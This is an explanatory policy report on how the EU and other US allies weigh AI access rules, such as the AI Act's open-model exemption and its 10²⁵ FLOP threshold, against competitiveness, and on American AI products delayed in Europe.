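# How allied governments weigh access rules for frontier AI models against competitiveness

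## What access rules are and who bears their cost

An access rule is a rule on who may obtain, inspect or use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and on what terms. American companies make most of the strongest models, so an access rule written by the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea or Australia applies largely to foreign firms whose products its own companies and ministries use. The usual objection to such rules is that they damage competitiveness. This is hard to test as it stands, because "competitiveness" covers several different aims and because a firm that must comply with a rule can often pass the cost to somebody else.

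### Models, weights and providers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold usually base it on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. White House economic advisers counted 331 models above 10²³ FLOP worldwide as of 2024, 154 of them American, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained with roughly that much compute, so a legal threshold at that level covers hundreds of models that nobody now calls frontier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its label for the most capable models, above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times that level.

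Training a model means adjusting its weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes weights as numerical parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network, and so determine how an input becomes an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for another purpose or remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sells only the use of the model. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers, and they lose the service when the developer switches it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

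Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the firm that develops it and places it on the market. A bank that buys access to a model and builds a customer service tool on it is not that model's provider, though every rule that binds the provider may also affect the bank.

### Four kinds of access rule

Some access rules concern whether developers publish their models' weights. A government can require publication, exempt developers who publish from other duties, or make publication a condition of public funding or computing time. CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier models and found that nearly all require developers to protect weights against unauthorised access, so a requirement to publish would conflict with most of them. Exemptions and conditions leave the decision to the developer, although a start-up with no other source of computing power may have little choice but to publish.

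Regulator access is a government body's right or permission to obtain information about a model or to test it. CSIS found wide agreement on information among the nine frameworks it reviewed, which call for developers to keep a safety plan, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the model's risks and reduce them. CSIS calls this an emerging global baseline, which somewhat overstates its reach, since six of the frameworks are American state bills and a seventh is a proposal by the American developer Anthropic. There is no such agreement on testing by outsiders. Illinois requires developers to hire an independent evaluator, while California and New York dropped that requirement and ask developers only whether they used one. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing before release, and five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,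 Microsoft and xAI) have agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An allied government that makes testing compulsory therefore requires American firms to do something that is voluntary under US federal policy.

Other rules set conditions for selling a model. To start or continue doing business in a country, a supplier may have to appoint a local representative, document the model's risks or report serious incidents. These conditions can include giving regulators access, and a single statute often combines both kinds of rule. A supplier that refuses the conditions loses its customers in that country, so the conditions have more force where the market is larger.

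The supplier's government can also limit who abroad may use a model. On 12 June 2026 the American government issued an export control directive that cut off non-Americans from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Allied governments have no vote on such rules and can only prepare for them or bargain over them afterwards.

### Where the models and the computing power are

*Tech race*, a report by the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, lists only one European model among the world's 64 best large language models. It is Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. The other 63 are American or Chinese, so Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia have none. A looser count gives a similar ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), as summarised by The Next Web (2026), counted 50 "notable" models from American companies in 2025 and 30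 from Chinese ones, double the Chinese number a year earlier.

Computing capacity is harder to count. The investor Judith Dada wrote in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot* that Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and America more than 75%. She names no source, but the figures can be traced through other publications. The Associated Press gave about 5% and 75% in *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026). A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, shows 75% for the United States and under 5% for the EU, and credits the research organisation Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve.

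The closest match at the Federal Reserve is a note by Haag (2025), *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, which uses Epoch AI's list of known AI computing clusters up to July 2025. The list covers an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity. The data file for the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) also draws on Epoch's cluster data and gives totals from which readers can calculate the shares. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* presents a later, separate dataset, built from customs records and chip production, that traces where chips went. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, lists Europe's AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more and measures capacity by electrical power.

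| Source | What the figure counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dada | Not stated | over 75% | not given | 5% |
| Haag | Known clusters by location, to July 2025 | 74% | 14% | 4.8% (EU) |
| Federal Reserve | Known clusters by location, July 2025 (shares by arithmetic) | 69% | 18% | 4% (EU) |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | within the remaining 18% |
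| Europe 2031 | Data centre power, 2026 | not given | about 11% | about 5% |

Dada's two figures are therefore close to the mid-2025 cluster data, with the American share rounded up and the EU standing in for all of Europe, including Britain and Norway. Her American figure may be low for the newest chips. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's numbers, puts the American share of new computing power at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The European 5% is less certain. Europe 2031 expects about 2 gigawatts on the continent by the end of 2026. If the world total grows about 2.2-fold from 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, as the project assumes, Europe's share would be roughly 3%. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the major AI data centres that Europe has publicly reported appear to contain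 less computing power combined than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

All of these figures describe where machines are or where chips arrived. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's cluster list, warns that location does not determine who uses the machines, since many customers rent computing power remotely. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, wherever the machines were. Oxford University counted 87 AI computing hubs under American companies, 39 under Chinese companies and six under European ones, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. A data centre in Norway or Portugal may therefore raise the share of computing power located in Europe without giving any European government a say over the models that run there.

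### Three meanings of competitiveness

A government that worries about competitiveness may be thinking of its own AI developers. Allied developers are far behind those in the United States, and money explains much of the gap. In figures Haag compiled, private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States, about $50 billion in the EU, $28 billion in Britain and $6 billion in Japan. Regulation may add to developers' difficulties, but an investment gap of that size would remain even without access rules.

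Competitiveness may instead mean the productivity of the domestic firms that use AI, and here the allies look much less weak. Soumaya Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, grants that Europe is nowhere near the top as a producer but finds the boom in European economic data. National statistics that Haag collected in 2025 showed 19.8% of German firms using AI, against 9.4% in the United States, 9.9% in France and 9.0% in Britain. The American survey counts use in the past two weeks and the European one counts use over a year, so the German lead may partly reflect that difference. The United States is well ahead on another measure, the AI skills that workers list on LinkedIn. Still, the adoption figures show no gap close to that of one model in 64.

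The third meaning is a government's bargaining position with the United States. Dada's main argument, which uses this meaning, is that since European frontier models may fail, Europe should secure access to American ones and needs something to trade for it. She proposes a coalition of "middle powers" that could offer Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and Japanese chip-making equipment. According to ECFR, the G7 and EU economies, South Korea and Taiwan together provided 81% of China's imports of chip-making equipment in 2024, with the Netherlands alone providing 21% and Japan 30%. But that total includes American suppliers, and it measures leverage over Beijing, so it doesn't show how much leverage the coalition would have over Washington.

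Dada also wants American firms to build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of computing capacity. But if American companies own the machines, an American directive can still stop the model, and Europe is left with buildings and grid connections. These give it some leverage in a negotiation, but less than the share of capacity suggests.

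A rule can serve one of these aims and damage another. For example, a government might lend a domestic developer public computing time on condition that it publish the weights of the model it trains. Local manufacturers could then run the model without paying the developer, and no foreign government could withdraw it from them, so users would gain and the country would depend a little less on the United States. But the developer could no longer charge for exclusive access, and its competitors, including American ones, might build on its work. Whether the condition is good for competitiveness depends on whose competitiveness the government means.

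Calls for lighter regulation face the same difficulty. The EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy asked on 30 November 2026 for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Simpler rules would save developers and users money. They might also leave the EU with less to offer Washington in negotiations, since it cannot trade a concession it has already made for its own reasons.

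### Formal and effective burden

Whoever a rule names bears its formal burden, but the effective burden falls on whoever ends up paying. Economists draw the same distinction for taxes. A shop hands over the sales tax, but its customers may pay most of it through higher prices.

Legislators decide whom a rule legally binds. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers, whereas an earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would also have bound auditors and the companies that supply computing power, as CSIS notes. Who actually bears the cost depends on company size, prices and the supplier's alternatives.

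A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of revenue from a smaller firm. A hypothetical rule might cost every provider 3 million a year for lawyers, documentation and tests. That would be 1% of revenue for a firm with revenue of 300 million, but under 0.005% for a firm with revenue of 65 billion, a burden more than 200 times lighter. If the smaller firm were the domestic one, a rule that politicians presented as a check on American giants would fall most heavily, relative to revenue, on their local competitor.

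Thresholds exist to prevent this. If the invented rule applied only above 500 million in revenue, the smaller firm would pay nothing and the larger one would still pay its 3 million. A threshold based on training computation is less direct because it rests on the assumption that only rich firms can afford the largest training runs. That assumption can be wrong. A young company with hardly any sales may cross the threshold by spending nearly all its capital on one very large run, while a huge company with a modest model stays below it. American bills often set the computation threshold high, and some add a test of revenue or computing cost. The EU covers more firms because its thresholds are lower and it can also designate smaller models directly.

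If a threshold works as intended, almost every firm above it will be American or Chinese, because that is where most frontier models are developed. American officials can then present a rule that protects small firms as one that discriminates against foreign ones. An allied government that spares its own developers compliance costs may therefore face more friction with Washington.

Large suppliers can also shift the cost by raising prices or withholding the product. Raising prices is easier if competitors face the same rule and harder if customers can use an exempt open-weight model instead. For the 65-billion firm in the example, the necessary increase would be too small for most customers to notice. Withholding the product matters more, and the incentive to do it depends on the firm's profit in that country rather than its worldwide revenue. Suppose the firm earns 20 million a year in a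 small country, of which 2 million is profit before compliance. Compliance costs 3 million, so leaving the country saves it 1 million a year. Its former customers must then use a weaker model or none, and some may switch to a local developer. A small country can lower this risk by accepting the documents that suppliers already prepare for a larger market, which brings the extra cost of selling there close to zero.

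A delay works the same way while it lasts, and so does a limit that the supplier's own government imposes. The American directive of June 2026 applied to Anthropic, which lost its foreign users' business. Those users lost access to the models, and their governments had no threshold or exemption of their own to soften the loss.

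## How the EU came to exempt open models from part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under an open licence from some of the paperwork required of other developers. Negotiators agreed on this exemption in December 2023, after France, Germany and Italy had argued that binding rules on models would hold back Europe's own AI companies. American and Chinese developers can use the exemption too, and the negotiating documents only partly support the view that it was meant to favour European companies.

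An EU law needs the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. The European Commission writes the first proposal and joins them in closed talks known as trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft classified AI systems by their use. That scheme had no obvious place for a single model that could draft contracts, tutor children and write software.

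### Parliament's duties for foundation models

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position, which added Article 28b on "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, test the model with independent experts, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. It would have had to give documentation to companies that built products on the model and keep that documentation for ten years. Developers of generative models would also have had to add safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

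Parliament's text defined "large training runs" as those above a very high level of computation, but the duties in Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. The text exempted AI components under free and open-source licences from the Act in most cases, but denied that exemption to foundation models, so a start-up with twenty employees that gave its model away would have had the same duties as Google.

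### The paper of November 2023

By the autumn, negotiators were discussing a tiered version that would impose the strictest obligations only on the largest developers. France and Germany then asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out of a meeting. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said on that day he would have put the chance of agreement at 10% at best, according to the IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

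France, Germany and Italy set out the alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only mandatory part would be a model card, in which each developer would give such things as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches.

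The governments also opposed having two tiers, even though tiers would have put the burden on the largest developers, most of them American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if only the big ones had to follow the code. The worry makes sense because customers can take compliance as a sign of quality. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules on models would crush small firms, and a voluntary standard open to everyone would have offered the same sign of quality.

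The proposal would also have shifted legal duties from model developers to the companies that built on their models. According to Fortune (2023), the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath. A European company that built a medical or hiring tool on GPT-4 would have carried the legal duties for a model it had not made and could not inspect. The model card was supposed to give such companies the information they needed, so the lack of early sanctions was more serious for them than for OpenAI.

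GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* reported that Apple, Google, Ericsson and SAP were among the signatories of a letter supporting the plan, while one member of Parliament called it "a declaration of war". Another round of technical talks on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

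### The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral, a French start-up founded in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a young German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, had pressed for much the same position. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a foundation model to the programming language C. He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the rules of C are public, whereas a company that builds on a language model can't tell from using it what data went into training or what dangers the developer found in its tests.

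Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, documented how much access Aleph Alpha and Mistral had to policymakers. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, at least one of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate the use of models and not the models themselves. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company's founding. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he called for more regulation, even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's.

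This shows that the companies had access to their governments and agreed with them, but it is weaker evidence that they changed anyone's mind. The Commission's 2021 draft had regulated uses of AI, so the governments could present their position as a return to the original plan. The German government also had its own motives. An economy ministry memo of April 2023 recommended making the ministry visible in AI because the press was covering the subject so widely. Other companies were lobbying too. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all sent their chief executives to Europe.

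### The December compromise

The last trilogue began on 6 December. By the next day the negotiators had a provisional text on models, which Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised from a report by the news site Euractiv. The text kept the tiers, automatically placed every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in the upper tier, and left open-source models largely outside the rules. The negotiators agreed on the whole Act on 9 December.

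Neither side got what it had asked for. Parliament kept binding duties, which the three governments had opposed, but most of the demanding ones applied only to models above the threshold. The governments had to accept two tiers, but developers in the lower tier mainly had to provide documentation. The November paper had proposed much the same, though the law made it mandatory.

It is uncertain who first proposed the open-source exemption in the closed talks. The November paper did not request one and mentions openness only as a quality of digital markets. Mistral did lobby behind closed doors for exemptions for some AI systems, according to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ. The exemption went further than some of the people it was meant to help had asked. Open Future, an organisation that advocates open technology, had not wanted it, and had joined open-source developers that year in proposing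 documentation and transparency duties for all models, with heavier duties for the most advanced. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Paul Keller objected that open developers could now document their models less thoroughly than closed developers, and that companies might adopt an open licence simply to avoid the paperwork.

### The duties in Article 53 and the exemption

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". Article 53 gives providers of these models four main duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets them out in the wording in force since July 2026, and that year's amendments did not change them.

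Under point (a), the provider must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this technical documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under point (b), it must give companies that want to build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal obligations. Under point (c), it must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices from authors and publishers who refuse the use of their work. Under point (d), it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. A provider may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies.

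Providers of open models are exempt from points (a) and (b). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it, but not the training data. The accounting firm BDO points out in *Navigating the AI Act* that a qualifying provider from outside the EU also need not appoint a representative in the Union.

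| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | yes | no | yes |
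| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

If a developer publishes a model's weights and explains its architecture, outsiders can study the model directly, which makes some of the paperwork redundant. But published weights reveal very little about whose books and articles the developer copied, so the two duties that protect authors still apply. A European company that builds on an exempt model, however, has to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish, and if that is too little, it has to pay to find out the rest.

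Article 53 lets developers keep their models' weights private if they prepare two sets of documents. The Act rewards openness by waiving these documents, but the reward is modest because, according to Keller, any well-run open-source project would produce them anyway. Few developers would give up the chance to sell exclusive access to a valuable model just to avoid preparing them.

Providers of open models that pose systemic risk are not exempt from any of their obligations, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns. Publishing a model can substitute for describing it, but the provider still has to assess its risks and protect it against attackers. A provider that later discovers a dangerous ability also cannot recall the published copies.

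### The line at 10²⁵ FLOP

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of a model above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge.

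The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far. It estimates that training such a model costs tens of millions and says that a handful of companies currently make them. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 had crossed the threshold.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its position with a common rule of thumb:

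training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of their network, and the idle part uses almost no compute.

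Mistral reports that Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 294 billion operations per token (6 × 49 billion). At that rate, a model of this design would reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. Training on 20 trillion tokens would use 59% of the threshold, and 40 trillion would exceed it by 18%. These token counts are illustrative. Mistral's legal status depends on how many tokens the company actually used and on any further training it did, since the Act counts the cumulative total.

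A model with 400 billion parameters that uses all of them at once would exceed the Act's training-compute threshold after only 4.2 trillion tokens. Developers can therefore stay under the threshold more easily with a design that activates few parameters at a time, even if the model is no less capable. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* (2023) called the threshold arbitrary and said it had at best a limited relationship to real-world impact. The legislators foresaw some of this, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

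The exemption helps a European developer trying to catch up only while its models are comparatively small. If the developer raises enough money to train models at the scale of the leading American companies, it loses the exemption and takes on the heavier duties at the same time.

### Who gained from the exemption

Providers don't apply for the exemption. A provider whose model meets the conditions doesn't have to write the documents, so there is no list of applicants to show who has relied on the exemption, but it is possible to check who stood to benefit.

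Mistral and Aleph Alpha seemed the most likely companies to benefit from the exemption. Reuters reporters Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo named both among Europe's notable open-source companies when the draft exemption leaked. But in February 2024 Mistral launched Mistral Large, a closed model meant to compete with GPT-4, according to InCyber's *European Union to study Mistral AI / Microsoft partnership*. An open-source exemption could not help that model, though Mistral could still use it for others. Mistral had evidently concluded that its strongest model was worth more if only it and its partners could sell it.

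The best-known open model at the time, Meta's Llama 2, was American. PYMNTS's *Europe's AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models* used it as an example and contrasted it with the closed models of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Meta's benefit from the exemption depended on its licence. inno3's *Open source and AI* describes the Llama models as "open washing", because Meta called them open while restricting how people could use them. A licence with such restrictions may fail the test in Article 53.

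Chinese developers can qualify on the same terms. In November 2026 Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, described running the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. If "27B" is the parameter count, as is usual, the model would need about 62 trillion training tokens to cross the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. Below that threshold and with a suitable licence, Alibaba would need little more than a copyright policy and a summary of its training content to comply.

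The exemption was poorly targeted as protection for European industry. It gave open European developers a small advantage over closed American ones but none over Meta or Alibaba. It also saved foreign developers the cost of appointing an EU representative, which European companies never had to pay. A measure favouring only European firms would have been openly discriminatory, but an exemption for small companies would have come closer to the stated purpose.

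### Mistral's deal with Microsoft and the governments' defence

On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million, convertible into shares at Mistral's next funding round. According to The Next Web's *EU antitrust case against Microsoft-Mistral deal amounts to 'decisive influence'* (2024), Mistral received access to Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft could offer Mistral's models to its Azure cloud customers.

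Brussels reacted badly to the news. Zenner recalled that the French government had argued for months that European companies should be able to grow without American or Chinese help, and that Mistral had warned it would have to turn to Microsoft or a similar partner unless negotiators softened the Act. "Now they got all their wishes, and they do it anyway," he said in Computing's *Critics furious about Microsoft-Mistral AI partnership*. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral's talks with Microsoft had overlapped with its lobbying. The French government denied prior knowledge of the partnership.

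Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. Mistral was campaigning for European independence while negotiating with an American partner, but this overlap does not prove that Microsoft used it as a front. Zenner's phrase "all their wishes" is an overstatement, because the Act kept both the binding duties and the tiers. His criticism is strongest on the link between regulation and independence, since Mistral wanted computing power and customers from Microsoft, and no wording of the AI Act could have supplied either.

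The governments' defenders made most of their case before the deal. President Emmanuel Macron told an audience in Toulouse on 11 December 2023 that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating things it no longer produced, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications, not the technology, if it wanted to compete at the top level in AI, as quoted by DailyAI. On this view, a start-up with little revenue should spend its money on engineers before lawyers, and €15 million from Microsoft is a reason to make Europe an easier place to grow. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's digital chief, answered in remarks to the Financial Times, relayed by Slashdot, that clear rules help start-ups by creating legal certainty.

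The start-ups ended up content with the Act. Mensch called the final version "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha credited late improvements. A year later, in March 2025, Mensch said that the law had been premature and too focused on technology but was workable, and that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). He named fragmented markets and the ambition of European companies to integrate AI as major challenges. Defenders of the three governments can argue that the Act became workable because those governments fought for changes, while critics can argue that regulation was never what held Mistral back. The duties Parliament originally proposed never took effect, so there is no record of how much they would have burdened companies.

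## American AI products delayed or withheld in Europe

People who argue that European rules limit Europe's access to AI usually point to products that American companies held back. Meta has refused to license its multimodal Llama models to European developers since 2024, and Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones about five months late. Both companies blamed laws other than the AI Act. Meta complained of uncertainty over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 competition law that requires the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", to give rivals access on equal terms.

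### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images, audio or video as well as text, within months. It would not release the model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The underlying dispute was about training data. In May 2024 Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it says it sent EU users more than 2 billion notices explaining how to opt out. In June it received an order to pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later privacy regulators from across the region sent it dozens of questions.

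The GDPR's wording alone can't explain Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal model from the EU. Britain has a nearly identical law, and Meta planned to release the model there, as ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted. Meta also kept offering text-only Llama models in the EU, although the GDPR protects personal data in text as well as in photographs. Meta said European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. If so, slow and uncertain enforcement kept the model out of the EU, and amending the law would not necessarily have changed that.

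Meta then made the exclusion a licence term. The use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withheld the rights to the multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, quoted the clause and found that Hugging Face, the site from which most developers download open models, was blocking downloads from the EU. Llama 3.3 came with the same clause, but it had no practical effect because the model was text only, as Meta's account told a user who asked on the model's page (*Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). The clause mattered much more for Llama 4, released in April 2025, because all of its models were multimodal. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported that the whole release was closed to European developers.

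Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* makes an exception for end users of products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how far the exception goes:

- A company based outside the EU may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it in the EU.
- It may have developers in its EU office do the work.
- Its EU-based affiliates may take no part in development or distribution.
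- An EU resident who works for such a company may use the models at work but not for personal projects.

A start-up in Boston could therefore sell a Llama 4 product in Berlin that a Berlin start-up could not legally build. Axios had reported in 2024 that Meta's decision might also stop non-European companies from offering such products in Europe, but the actual licence restricted only European developers. This arrangement may have reduced Meta's legal exposure in the EU, but it did not keep the models from European consumers.

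Meta began training on EU users' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator reviewed its plans. That settled much of the original dispute, yet Meta's FAQ still lists the restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. The company may have had no reason to rewrite the licences of old models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The standard Apache licence excludes no region, so European developers could get a multimodal model from Meta almost two years after Llama 3.2, although it was a small one meant to run on a laptop.

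The GDPR was still in force, so Meta evidently did not need it repealed. Competition is a more likely reason for the change. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) described the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day criticising American restrictions for helping "foreign labs".

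### Apple Intelligence and Live Translation

On 21 June 2024 Apple said it would withhold three features from EU customers that year because of regulatory uncertainty under the DMA. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024) lists them as Apple Intelligence, iPhone Mirroring (which shows and controls an iPhone from a Mac) and improved screen sharing. According to Silicon Republic, Margrethe Vestager responded on 27 June by calling it "very interesting" that Apple would deploy AI where it had no duty to enable competition. She took the announcement as an admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* reported that other critics accused Apple of using its customers to pressure the EU.

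European Mac owners got Apple Intelligence in October 2024, according to ITdaily's *Apple Intelligence arrives in Europe for iPhone and iPad users*, the same month Apple launched it in American English. European iPhones and iPads got it on 31 March 2025, the day it first became available in French, German, Italian, Spanish, Japanese and Korean (Apple, 2025). French speakers therefore waited as long for a version in their own language as Japanese speakers did, although the DMA doesn't apply in Japan. The additional delay affected Europeans willing to use it in English, who could have had it on their iPhones five months earlier if they had lived elsewhere.

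Live Translation, which translates conversations through Apple's AirPods earphones, reached the EU after a shorter delay. It launched in the United States with iOS 26 in September 2025, and Apple scheduled its EU release for December, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Expands Live Translation on AirPods to EU* (2025). BGR's *iOS 26.2 Is Now Available* confirms that it arrived with that update. Apple (2025) attributed the delay to extra engineering work to comply with the DMA.

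Apple had meanwhile asked for the repeal of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) listed the delayed features, including iPhone Mirroring and two location features in Maps, and predicted that the list would grow. The company said it could not offer a feature to its EU users until the feature worked with other companies' products, and that the Commission had rejected its suggestions for protecting users' data. The Commission replied that it had "absolutely no intention" of repealing the DMA, according to Fortune (2025).

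### Siri AI

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argued that under the Commission's reading of the law, any rival assistant would get access to messages, files and purchases, and could act in other apps without the user's continuing control. The security concern is real, because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or alter files. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same functions. It would have phased this in over 18 months, with Siri AI already available.

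The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only". ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported his claim that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He also said that Apple had been unable to develop interoperability that met European privacy and security standards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations* (2026). Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* quotes a Commission statement that the DMA does not forbid the launch but requires Apple to give third parties access to equivalent features.

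Apple's and the Commission's accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Both describe a period of up to 18 months, a long time in this market, in which Siri AI would have run on European iPhones before its rivals had full access. Apple considered this a safe transition, while the Commission considered it a head start.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, held talks with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, which iClarified described as constructive (*Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU*, 2026). Siri AI had been running on European Macs since September 2026, but by early November Apple had still given no date for iPhones, according to the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

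| Product | First release elsewhere | Law the company blamed | Arrival in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
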